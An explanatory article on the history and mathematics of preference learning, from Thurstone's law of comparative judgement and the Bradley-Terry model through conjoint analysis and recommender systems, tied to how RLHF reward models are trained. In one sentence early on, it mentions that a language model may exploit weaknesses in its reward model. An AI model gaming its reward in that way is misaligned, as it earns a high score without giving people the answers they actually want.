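# How conjoint analysis and recommender systems shaped preference learning for AI alignment

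## How do choices between options become numbers on a scale?

Preference learning is the estimation of what people value from their choices and ratings. It began in psychology in the 1920s, when Louis Thurstone worked out how to place weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting on a numerical scale by asking people to compare them. Economists adopted it to forecast travel. Marketing researchers developed it into conjoint analysis, a survey method that infers the value of each feature of a product from people's judgements of whole products. The builders of search engines and recommender systems use closely related methods to learn from clicks and ratings. AI developers now use preference learning for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

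Most people can say which of two answers or two brands of coffee they prefer, but nobody can say that an answer is worth 3.7 or a coffee 12. Economists call such a number utility. It represents how much a person values an option, and researchers in all these fields have to infer it from choices or ratings because nobody can observe it. The formulas they use date from 1927 to 1974, and one of them is now a standard part of training chatbots.

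In that training, raters compare a language model's answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these judgements. It predicts what raters will prefer and gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The "reward" in reinforcement learning corresponds to "utility" in the older choice models, according to *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo.

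### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this inconsistency to place the specimens on a scale. He supposed that each time the observer sees a specimen, it produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The judgements split nearly evenly when two specimens lie close together on the scale, because their impressions often swap order, and almost always go the same way when the specimens lie far apart. The proportion of judgements favouring one specimen therefore gives the distance between the two.

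To make this exact, let S₁ and S₂ be the typical impressions of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and r the correlation between the fluctuations within one judgement. Thurstone took the fluctuations to be normal (bell-shaped). The difference between two such impressions is then normal as well, and the law follows:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgements that favour the first specimen, converted into standard deviations with a table of the normal distribution. It is 0 if half the judgements favour the first specimen and 1 if 84% do.

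In this form the law has too many unknowns, because every new pair brings its own correlation. Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, makes all the fluctuations equally large and independent of one another. With their common standard deviation as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂, where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. Solving for the probability gives

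P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A distance of 1 means that the first specimen wins 76% of the time, and a distance of 2 means 92%. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected the slightly less restrictive Case IV to prove more useful. The models that AI developers use make the Case V simplification.

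Reward models also depend on Thurstone's Case II. His law of comparative judgment originally described one observer who judges the same pair hundreds of times, and Case II extends it to a group whose members judge each pair once. Thurstone thought this extension was safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models as models of the combined preferences of many crowdworkers.

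Thurstone regarded his scale as "at best an artificial construct", not a physical quantity in the head. He chose its spacing so that the fluctuations would be normally distributed. He could then check the scale for consistency, since the spacing implied by one specimen's fluctuations should match the spacing implied by the others'. He later tried the law on people's preferences among nationalities, and in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* he called this a rather severe test.

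Economists later called this kind of model a random utility model, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. Later versions change the distribution of the noise, the number of options, or how utility depends on an option's features.

### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each option has a positive number, its worth π, and

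P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

An option with worth 3 beats an option with worth 1 in three comparisons out of four. If the score s is the logarithm of the worth, the same formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. At a difference of 0, each option wins half the time. At a difference of 1, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and A wins 73% of the time. At a difference of 2, the odds are 7.39 to 1 and A wins 88% of the time. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.72 but raises the probability by less than the point before.

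Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest in the subject to sensory testing, in which people judge tastes, smells, colours or sounds and tire if they face many samples at once. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, *The rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, takes its title from the statistics of experiments, and its example was roast pork. Two tasters compared meat from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair, and one ranked the first diet last while the other ranked it first. Accounts of AI training often state that Bradley and Terry built their model for chess, which is wrong by Bradley's own account. A Stanford University textbook on preference learning, for example, says they introduced it in 1952 to rank chess players.

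It was Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, who applied the model to chess. According to Bradley, Zermelo was apparently also the first to propose it, in 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) dates Zermelo's work to 1928 and describes Bradley and Terry's as an independent rediscovery. Elo ratings, a closely related method that chess players still use, may have contributed to the confusion over who worked on chess.

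Bradley shows how to fit the model using data from a taste test that Dykstra published in 1960. People made 372 comparisons among four variations of one product. Each row below shows how often one variation beat each of the others. The last two columns give the fitted worths and the scores, with the first variation's score set to 0.

| Variation | Beat 1 | Beat 2 | Beat 3 | Beat 4 | Total wins | Worth | Score |
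|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 39 | 17 | – | – | 56 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | – | – | 45 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

The calculation starts by giving each of the four variations a worth of 0.25. For each opponent of variation 1, it divides the number of comparisons between the two by the sum of their worths, then adds the results: 140/0.5 + 54/0.5 + 57/0.5 = 502. Variation 1 won 66 times, so its new worth before rescaling is 66/502, or 0.131. The calculation repeats this for the other three variations, then rescales the four worths so that they sum to 1, which gives variation 1 a worth of 0.137. That worth falls to 0.119 after the second round and settles at 0.108 after about ten rounds.

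At that point each variation's expected wins match its observed wins in total, though not pair by pair. Variation 1 has 24.1 expected wins over variation 2 and 17.3 and 24.5 over the other two, compared with 28, 15 and 23 observed. Both sets add up to 66. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, these totals are the only part of the outcomes that affects the fit.

Variation 4 gets a higher score than variation 1 despite winning fewer times, because it took part in only 115 comparisons, while variation 1 took part in 251. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4, but their scores predict that 3 would win 62% of the time. A scale is useful in practice because four options make six pairs, and three score differences are enough to cover them all.

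The saving comes from assuming that the odds of 2 over 3, multiplied by the odds of 3 over 1, equal the odds of 2 over 1. Bradley tested this assumption on Dykstra's data and found no reason to doubt the model (a chi-square statistic of 2.02 with two degrees of freedom). In his experience the model usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Variations of a single food are an easy case in that respect, whereas two chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else at once.

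The method also requires that lower-ranked options sometimes beat higher-ranked ones. If variations 2 and 3 had won every comparison with 1 and 4, no finite gap between the two groups would fit best, because a wider gap would always make the results more probable.

### From pairs to longer menus

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. Under his choice axiom, removing options from a menu does not change the odds between those that remain. Suppose a diner orders fish half the time, and chicken and a vegetable dish a quarter of the time each. If the kitchen runs out of the vegetable dish, under the axiom the diner will choose fish two times in three and chicken one time in three, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. In general, the probability of choosing an option from a shortlist is its probability on the full menu divided by the total full-menu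 probability of everything on the shortlist.

As Hamilton and colleagues show in a few lines, choices obey the axiom for every shortlist if and only if each option has a worth π such that

P(i from the menu) = π(i) / (sum of π over the menu)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Three options with scores of 0, 1 and 2 have worths of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so people choose them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Without the lowest-scoring option, people choose the other two 27% and 73% of the time, which matches a score difference of 1.

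The constancy of the odds is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding or removing a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. Luce argued for the axiom in simple decisions, but thought that complex decisions, which people make in stages, would depend on how they grouped the options along the way. In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu objected that the axiom fails when the third option is nearly identical to one of the others.

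Luce's formula is also a random utility model, provided that the noise has the right shape. That shape is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with its longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Add independent Gumbel noise to the scores of A and B, and write t for exp(−x) and π for exp(s), as before. The probability that B's noisy utility falls below x is exp(−π(B)t). The density of A's noisy utility at x is π(A)t × exp(−π(A)t). A wins if its utility lands at some x and B's falls below it, so multiply the two expressions and integrate over every x. The change of variable from x to t uses up one factor of t, and what remains is

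P(A over B) = ∫ π(A) exp(−(π(A) + π(B))t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

which equals π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). With more options on the menu, their worths simply join the sum in the exponent. Had the noise been normal, the difference between A's and B's noise would have been normal too, and the result would have been Thurstone's Φ.

Hamilton and colleagues report a rationale for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. If a sensation is the average of a great many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal, but if it is the largest of them, the distribution approaches the Gumbel for most of the usual kinds of stimuli. It would be hard to establish which of these happens when a person reads two paragraphs of text, but the difference scarcely matters in ordinary use. Gumbel noise produces a logistic curve, which gives 73% at a score difference of 1 and 88% at a difference of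 2. A normal curve scaled to match it at 1 gives 89% at 2. The curves differ much only at the extremes. At a difference of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 1,000 under the normal, and a few hundred choices would not show which was right.

Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, made these ideas into a forecasting tool. His conditional logit model circulated as a working paper, McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and appeared in print in 1974. McFadden made utility depend on the measurable features of each option. For a commuter who chooses among car, bus and train, the utility v of each might be a weighted sum of its travel time and its cost, and

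P(i) = exp(k × v(i)) / (sum of exp(k × v) over the menu)

The number k is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. When k is very large, people almost always take the option with the highest v. Once researchers have estimated the weights, they can use an option's features to predict demand for it before it exists.

McFadden also reinterpreted the noise. Psychologists had treated choice as intrinsically probabilistic, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic, and the noise as everything the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, but they differ on what happens when a rater sees the same pair again. The rater may well choose differently if choice is probabilistic, but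 will repeat the first answer under McFadden's interpretation, where the variation is between raters. Data with only one answer from each rater are consistent with both interpretations.

McFadden tested the model early on by forecasting how many San Francisco commuters would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway. In an essay for ACCESS Magazine, where he names Thurstone and Luce among his influences, he recalls surveying commuters before the railway opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But he says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are right, and the same caution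 applies to any model checked only by how often it predicts the overall choice.

### The loss that trains a reward model

A reward model is a random utility model of this kind with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of time and cost. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a person asks who the president of South Africa is and gets answers from two language models. The first answer is Jacob Zuma. The second is Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, with a suggestion to check a recent source. The person prefers the second. The reward model turns the question and each answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for the smaller LLaMA models) and computes a score from each list. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two lists. In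 practice, developers train these weights together with the rest of the network.

Training needs a loss, a quantity that is large when the model predicts badly and that training makes smaller. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log(logistic(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the rater's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome, so unlikely choices change the scores much more than likely ones.

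Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as Bradley and Terry's maximum likelihood fit. In the taste test, the average loss is 0.69 if all four variations have the same score, and it falls to 0.55 at the fitted scores. Each variation had its own score to fit, whereas a reward model computes scores from the text, so it can score an answer that no rater has seen.

Lambert and colleagues print the loss with the sign reversed, as log(1 + exp(chosen − rejected)). The correct expression is log(1 + exp(rejected − chosen)), which is equivalent to the formula above. Minimising the printed version would train the reward model to give lower scores to the answers that raters liked. This is surely a misprint, because their text describes the loss as pushing the two scores apart, in line with normal practice.

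### What choices cannot determine

Every formula above depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B leaves s(A) − s(B) unchanged, so choices cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. The taste test shows that people preferred variation 2, but the same table could have come from four delicious products or four disgusting ones.

For reward models the gap is wider, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 100 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 100 from the score of every answer about tax law without changing the probability of any judgement in the data. Such comparisons therefore provide no evidence about whether a tax answer with a score of 4 is better than a recipe with a score of 3. If the scores look comparable, it is because of how the network generalises from one prompt to another.

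The unit of the scale is undetermined as well. Write the noise scale, meaning how random a person's choices are, as b:

P(A over B) = logistic((s(A) − s(B)) / b)

Suppose people choose A over B 88% of the time. A score difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1 fits this, as does a difference of 1 with a noise scale of one half, or a difference of 10 with a noise scale of 5. Doubling every score has the same effect on choices as halving the noise, so analysts fix the noise scale b at 1 and measure preferences in units of noise. Thurstone similarly took the size of the fluctuations as his unit, which he called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. A large gap between two fitted scores can then mean that people care a great deal about the difference, or that they care only a little and choose carefully. Koyejo advises standardising the scale before comparing scores from different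 datasets. The same ambiguity arises when comparing people, because some choose more erratically than others.

Only one of the two gaps affects which policy is best once a language model trains on the scores. The standard objective that Liu and colleagues give is the average score minus a constant τ times the distance from the starting model. Adding a number to every answer's score raises the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the same, even if the number differs from prompt to prompt. Doubling the scores changes the best policy in the same way as halving τ. The raters' choices don't fix the unit of the scores, so developers have to choose τ to determine how far the language model should move from its starting point for a higher score.

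## How does conjoint analysis work out what people value in a product?

McFadden could estimate how commuters weighed time against money because they were already choosing between cars and buses. A company planning a new camera has no such choices to study. It could ask customers how much each feature matters to them, but the premise of conjoint analysis is that people cannot reliably say (Orme, 2019, *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*). Researchers instead infer these values, which they call part-worths. A part-worth is the utility a product gets from one level of one feature, such as a price of $200 or a 5× zoom, and the product's total utility is the sum of its part-worths.

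### Scales from an ordering

Adding part-worths makes sense only if the features contribute to utility separately. In the early 1960s, mathematicians developed conjoint measurement, a theory of how to test this using only a ranking of combinations. Orme's history illustrates the idea with a small table in which one respondent ranked nine kinds of car from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Origin | All-wheel | Front-wheel | Rear-wheel |
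|---|---|---|---|
| Far East | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| USA | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Whatever the drive, this person prefers the Far East to Europe and Europe to the USA. Whatever the origin, all-wheel drive comes first and rear-wheel drive last. Additive utilities require more than that. The European all-wheel car beats the Far Eastern front-wheel car (2 against 3), so if utilities add up,

all-wheel + Europe > front-wheel + Far East

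The American front-wheel car also beats the European rear-wheel car (7 against 8), so

front-wheel + USA > rear-wheel + Europe

Adding the two lines and cancelling "front-wheel" and "Europe", which appear on both sides, leaves all-wheel + USA > rear-wheel + Far East. This matches the respondent's ranking, which put those cars 4th and 5th. If the two ranks had been swapped, the respondent's taste in each separate feature would have looked just as consistent, but no set of part-worths could have reproduced the table.

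One set of values that does reproduce the respondent's ranking gives 0, 2 and 6 to the USA, Europe and the Far East, and 0, 3 and 8 to rear-wheel, front-wheel and all-wheel drive. The nine sums, in the respondent's order, are then 14, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. But giving the origins 0, 2 and 13 and the drives 0, 10 and 22 produces the same order, so nine ranks are not enough to determine the values.

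Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved in 1964 that this freedom disappears when the levels are fine enough. Only one pair of scales fits, apart from the choice of zero and unit, if the ordering always passes the cancellation test, any step on one feature can be matched by a step on the other, and a further technical condition holds. Gerard Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) had already reached this result by a different mathematical route. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when a finite table is enough to fix the scales.

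Conjoint measurement works out how far apart options are in value by trading one feature against another. The person's ranking has to be perfectly consistent, and a single slip can break the method. The Bradley-Terry model also estimates these distances, but it needs some inconsistency in people's choices, because an option that always wins has no finite score. Marketing researchers kept the additive scales of conjoint measurement and later took their treatment of error from random utility models.

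### From sorting cards to making choices

Just before 1970, the marketing professor Paul Green saw that Luce and Tukey's paper might help explain how buyers make complex purchases. Green and Vithala Rao published the method in 1971 as *Conjoint Measurement for Quantifying Judgmental Data*. As Orme describes these early studies, a respondent sorted perhaps eighteen cards from best to worst. Each card described one product, such as a four-door European car with rear-wheel drive for $18,000. Researchers soon found that they got better data by asking respondents to rate each card, say out of ten, and they fitted the part-worths to these ratings by ordinary least squares.

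Richard Johnson of the research firm Market Facts had a client with 28 product features at about five levels each, far too many for cards, so he devised two-feature tables like the one above. In 1985 his company, Sawtooth Software, released a program that chose each respondent's questions. Critics thought it was dangerous to make such software so easy to use, and compared it to "giving dynamite to babies".

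Buyers don't usually rank or rate products, however; they choose one or buy nothing. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth's *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments* combined conjoint analysis with McFadden's choice model. Respondents chose from small sets of made-up products, and researchers used the logit formula to estimate part-worths from their choices. Orme considers this approach more defensible in theory and more natural for respondents, but inefficient. People have to read several descriptions to give one answer, and the answer shows which product they prefer but not how strongly. Choice-based studies became the most common kind of conjoint study only around the end of the 1990s, after better software and a new estimation method became available.

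### A study from start to finish

*Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2008) reports a typical choice-based study of digital cameras with 500 people from an online panel. The researchers first chose five features with four levels each: price ($200 to $500), resolution (2 to 5 megapixels), battery life (150 to 600 pictures), optical zoom (2× to 5×) and size. That makes 1,024 possible cameras. Each person answered 16 questions, each offering four cameras.

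Choosing which cameras to show is a problem in experimental design. If every cheap camera in the questionnaire also had a weak battery, nobody could tell whether people were reacting to the price or the battery. Standard "orthogonal" designs avoid this by showing every level equally often and combining the levels of different features evenly. These designs are the most efficient only if respondents are equally likely to choose any option, which would mean that all the part-worths are zero. For a question with two options, the information in an answer is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that the respondent picks the first. This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 for one that goes the same way nine times in ten. Researchers who already have rough part-worths from a pilot survey can therefore improve a design by offering products that are close in utility.

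Many questionnaires add a "none of these" option, which makes the utility of buying nothing a useful zero for the scale. The taste test that Bradley analysed had no such zero.

To see how the estimation works, suppose that a company tests only two prices and two zooms. The numbers here are invented. Two hundred people answer both questions:

| Question | Option | People choosing it | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
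| 1 | $400, 2× zoom | 50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | None | 150 | 1 |
| 2 | $200, 2× zoom | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | $400, 5× zoom | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 50 | 1 |

Buying nothing has a utility of 0 and therefore a worth of 1. In the logit model, choices are proportional to worths, so each camera's worth is the number of people who chose it divided by the number who chose "none" in the same question. The lower price raises the worth of a camera with a 2× zoom from 0.33 to 2, a factor of 6. The better zoom raises the worth of a $400 camera from 0.33 to 1, a factor of 3. Part-worths are the logarithms of these factors, 1.79 for the lower price and 1.10 for the better zoom. The basic camera, which has a 2× zoom and sells for $400, has a utility of −1.10.

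Nobody in the survey saw a $200 camera with a 5× zoom, but its predicted utility is −1.10 + 1.79 + 1.10 = 1.79. That is a worth of 6, so six people in seven would buy it if the alternative was buying nothing. If utility falls evenly as the price rises, the zoom is worth about $123 to these people (1.10/1.79 of $200).

A company can use the same numbers to simulate a market. Suppose a rival sells the $200 camera with a 2× zoom, and the company sells the 5× camera for $400. The rival's camera has a worth of 2, the company's has a worth of 1, and buying nothing has a worth of 1, so the company gets a quarter of the customers. At $300, its camera would have a worth of about 2.45. Its share would rise to 45%, and its revenue per hundred customers would rise from $10,000 to about $13,500. Managers can try out thousands of such changes, and Orme credits these simulators with turning obscure preference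 scores into something managers could use.

Real studies have too many part-worths to solve by hand, so software searches for the values that make all the recorded choices most probable. Researchers then test the result on holdout tasks, which are questions left out of the estimation. Abernethy and colleagues put four holdout questions straight after the 16 main ones, so that respondents wouldn't notice a break, and later asked people to rank six more cameras. Good predictions on holdouts show that the part-worths carry over to other survey questions. They may not carry over to spending real money, because survey answers have their own biases.

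### Hierarchical Bayes

The invented example treats 200 people as if they all had the same tastes. Companies usually want part-worths for each respondent, to find groups of customers who want different things, but one respondent's answers are rarely enough to estimate them. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, surveyed 354 people for a business school redesigning its executive programmes. The study had eight features with three or four levels each. Even with one level of each feature fixed at zero, each person had 18 part-worths to estimate but answered only 12 questions. Many quite different sets of part-worths would fit one person's 12 answers perfectly.

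Hierarchical Bayes supplements each person's answers with data from the rest of the sample. It assumes that people's part-worths follow a normal distribution across the population, and that each person chooses according to the logit formula with their own part-worths. The software estimates both layers together by repeatedly drawing plausible values for the population average, the spread around it, and each person's part-worths given that population and that person's answers. After thousands of rounds, it averages each person's draws to estimate their part-worths.

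This pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, more strongly when their own answers are less precise. Suppose a respondent's answers suggest a part-worth of 3 for zoom, with an error variance of 4, while the population has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, which gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If people differed more, with a population variance of 4, the weights would be equal and the estimate would be 2. The population distribution also includes correlations between part-worths. If people who care about zoom tend to tolerate high prices, an answer about one feature changes the estimate for the other.

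In *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser compare this pull to complexity control in machine learning, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its few data points too closely. In hierarchical Bayes, the strength of the pull depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia instead set it by cross-validation, in which the software hides some answers and checks how well it predicts them. Their method beat a standard version of hierarchical Bayes in six of eight simulated conditions with choice data. Both methods share information between people, and that seems to matter more than the difference between them, since methods that estimate each person alone often do worse than either.

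### Learning from differences

Chapelle and Harchaoui (2004), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, tried to make these calculations cheaper. Practitioners complained about the time that hierarchical Bayes took, because it draws samples over and over. Chapelle and Harchaoui looked for the single most probable set of part-worths instead, and simplified the description of how people vary. Their program minimises

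sum over people of [ −log P(person's answers) + (distance of the person's part-worths from the average)² ]

The logarithmic term is the same kind of loss that trains a reward model, and the squared distance pulls each person's fit towards the average. The program fits each person with the average held fixed, recomputes the average, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This took 1.8 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for the standard method.

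The quicker method was about as accurate as the standard one on most of the 11 commercial surveys that Chapelle and Harchaoui tested. When questions had two options, both methods mispredicted between 13% and 17% of the choices held back for testing. When questions had five options, they mispredicted between 45% and 51%, compared with 80% for random guessing. On one survey with four options, however, the quicker method was wrong 40% of the time and the standard one 25%. Chapelle and Harchaoui had removed every question that a respondent answered with "none", so these figures cover only questions where the respondent chose a product.

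They pointed out, too, that learning part-worths is a classification problem. Write each product as a list of ones and zeros that shows which levels it has. Its utility is then w · x, the sum of the part-worths w for the levels in the list x. If someone chooses product 1 over product 2, the part-worths should satisfy

w · (x₁ − x₂) > 0

A choice between two products therefore adds only the difference between their two lists to the data. A choice from four products adds three differences, one for each rejected product. The aim is to find weights that put as many of these differences as possible on the positive side of a boundary, much as an email filter separates spam from other messages. Any method for drawing such boundaries can be used. Logistic regression gives the Bradley-Terry model. Chapelle and Harchaoui also tried a support vector machine, which adds a penalty only when the chosen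 product's score doesn't exceed the rejected product's by a set margin. It did well on simulated data but was often less accurate than the Bayesian methods on the real surveys.

A reward model has the same structure, but it uses the network's numbers for each answer instead of the ones and zeros. A marketing researcher decides in advance which features count, such as zoom and battery life. A reward model learns its features in training, which makes it far more flexible, but those features have no labels, so nobody can tell from the model how much of one quality a rater was willing to give up for another.

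### Choosing the next question

When respondents can answer only a few questions, active query selection helps by choosing the next question based on how much its answer is expected to reveal about their preferences. Johnson's 1985 program did this for ratings, and some respondents said it was like playing chess against the computer. Toubia, Hauser and Simester used a geometric method to extend the idea to choices.

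Suppose a person has two unknown part-worths, one for a $200 price cut and one for a better zoom, each between 0 and 100. Each possible pair of values is a point in a square. If the person picks the better zoom over the price cut, and the answer contains no error, their point is in the half of the square where zoom is worth more. Another question, such as zoom against a smaller price cut, divides the remaining region again. With more part-worths, the region becomes a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, and each answer removes part of it.

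A good cut divides the region in half, so that the next region is half as large whatever the answer. If the pieces take up 90% and 10% of the region, the expected size of the next region is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the old one, because the respondent's part-worths are probably in the larger piece. The method cuts across the region's longest axis because the combination of part-worths along that axis is the most uncertain.

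To turn this into a question, Toubia and colleagues' algorithm surrounds the region with an ellipsoid, whose centre and axes are quick to calculate. For a question with four options, it takes the two longest axes and finds the four points where they leave the region. Each point represents one kind of person the respondent could still be. The algorithm then designs a product to suit each of the four, setting the budget for the designs so that someone at the centre would like them all about equally. The calculation is fast enough to run between web pages.

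They tested the method on simulated people, whose true part-worths they knew. When answers were reliable and preferences varied between people, polyhedral questions gave an average error of 0.57 with hierarchical Bayes estimation, compared with 0.82 for the standard design. Random questions gave 0.60, so most of that advantage came from dropping the standard design, which asks everybody the same questions. When answers were noisy and people's preferences were similar, the polyhedral method did worse than the standard design (1.03 against 0.96). The business school study showed that the method was practical with real people, but not that its questions were better, because everyone received the same kind.

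Chapelle and Harchaoui simulated a simpler rule, which offers products whose estimated utilities are as close as possible to each other. They asked 100 simulated consumers 16 questions each. The table shows the average error in the part-worths (lower is better).

| Answers | Preferences | Random questions | Standard design | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Similar | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
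| Noisy | Varied | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reliable | Similar | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reliable | Varied | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Adaptive questions, which a program picks using the respondent's earlier answers, cut the error by about a quarter when answers were reliable and preferences varied. When answers were noisy and preferences were similar, they were no better than random questions. In both studies, noise removed the benefit of adapting, though the results differ on whether random questions beat the standard design. Noise is most likely to decide an answer when the respondent likes the options about equally, and the program then uses that answer to pick the next question.

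The polyhedral method is especially vulnerable to this. One mistaken answer cuts away the part of the region that contains the person's true part-worths, and no later answer can restore it. In simulations with 500 people, Abernethy and colleagues found that the method's estimates stopped improving after a few questions, while those of their own method kept improving. Their method never rules out any part-worths. It fits them with a penalty on complexity and next asks about the direction in which the data constrain them least. In the camera study, which assigned 125 people to each of four kinds of questionnaire, it came first in 8 of 12 comparisons, though the winning margins were often too small to be statistically significant.

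Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) improved the polyhedral method by treating each answer as correct only with some probability, which they estimated from a pilot survey. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, describe a broader shift from geometric to probabilistic rules. They measure uncertainty about a person's preferences as entropy and choose the question they expect to reduce it most. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, choosing the best next question each time is also optimal for the whole questionnaire. Researchers later used adaptive questions to train agents.

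### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used conjoint analysis to study moral choices about self-driving cars. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it would kill. The outcomes took the place of products and varied on nine features: whether the victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Each session had 13 choices, and the website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

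For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters with one level than with the other, averaged over the scenarios' other features. They used these differences instead of fitting logit part-worths. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so people spared the young about three times in four. Preferences also varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. The respondents were volunteers, and most were young, educated men, so the sample was not representative despite including 40 million decisions.

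The main objection is that the website forced people to choose between lives and never let them say that the car should treat everyone equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). When they added that option, most people chose it for features such as sex, age and social status. The original data could not have shown this, because someone who rejected the comparison still had to click on one of the two groups, and the analysis counted that click as a preference.

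## How do search engines and recommender systems learn what users want?

A conjoint study needs a short list of features and respondents who will answer a dozen or more questions. That works for cameras, but web pages, news articles and films are far too numerous, and there is no agreed list of the features that matter in them. Builders of recommender systems addressed this by pooling ratings from many users. They and the builders of search engines also learned from clicks, purchases and viewing records, which don't require users to give an opinion.

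### Filling in a table of ratings

In the early 1990s, Usenet was a network of more than 8,000 online discussion groups, and almost everyone complained that much of it was not worth reading. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that let readers rate articles from 1 to 5 and predicted how they would rate articles they hadn't read. It assumed that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. This approach, called collaborative filtering, treats the ratings as a table with a column for each reader and a row for each article. Most of the cells are empty, and the system has to fill them in.

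To predict a rating for a reader called Ken, GroupLens first calculates how closely Ken's past ratings correlate with each other reader's. The correlation is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree, and it serves as that reader's weight:

prediction = Ken's average + (sum of weight × (rating − that reader's average)) / (sum of weights, ignoring signs)

Suppose everyone's average rating is 3, and Ken's ratings have a correlation of 1 with Meg's and −0.8 with Lee's. Meg gives a new article 5 and Lee gives it 2. The prediction for Ken is 3 + (1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1)/1.8 = 4.56. Lee's low rating raises the prediction because Ken usually likes what Lee dislikes.

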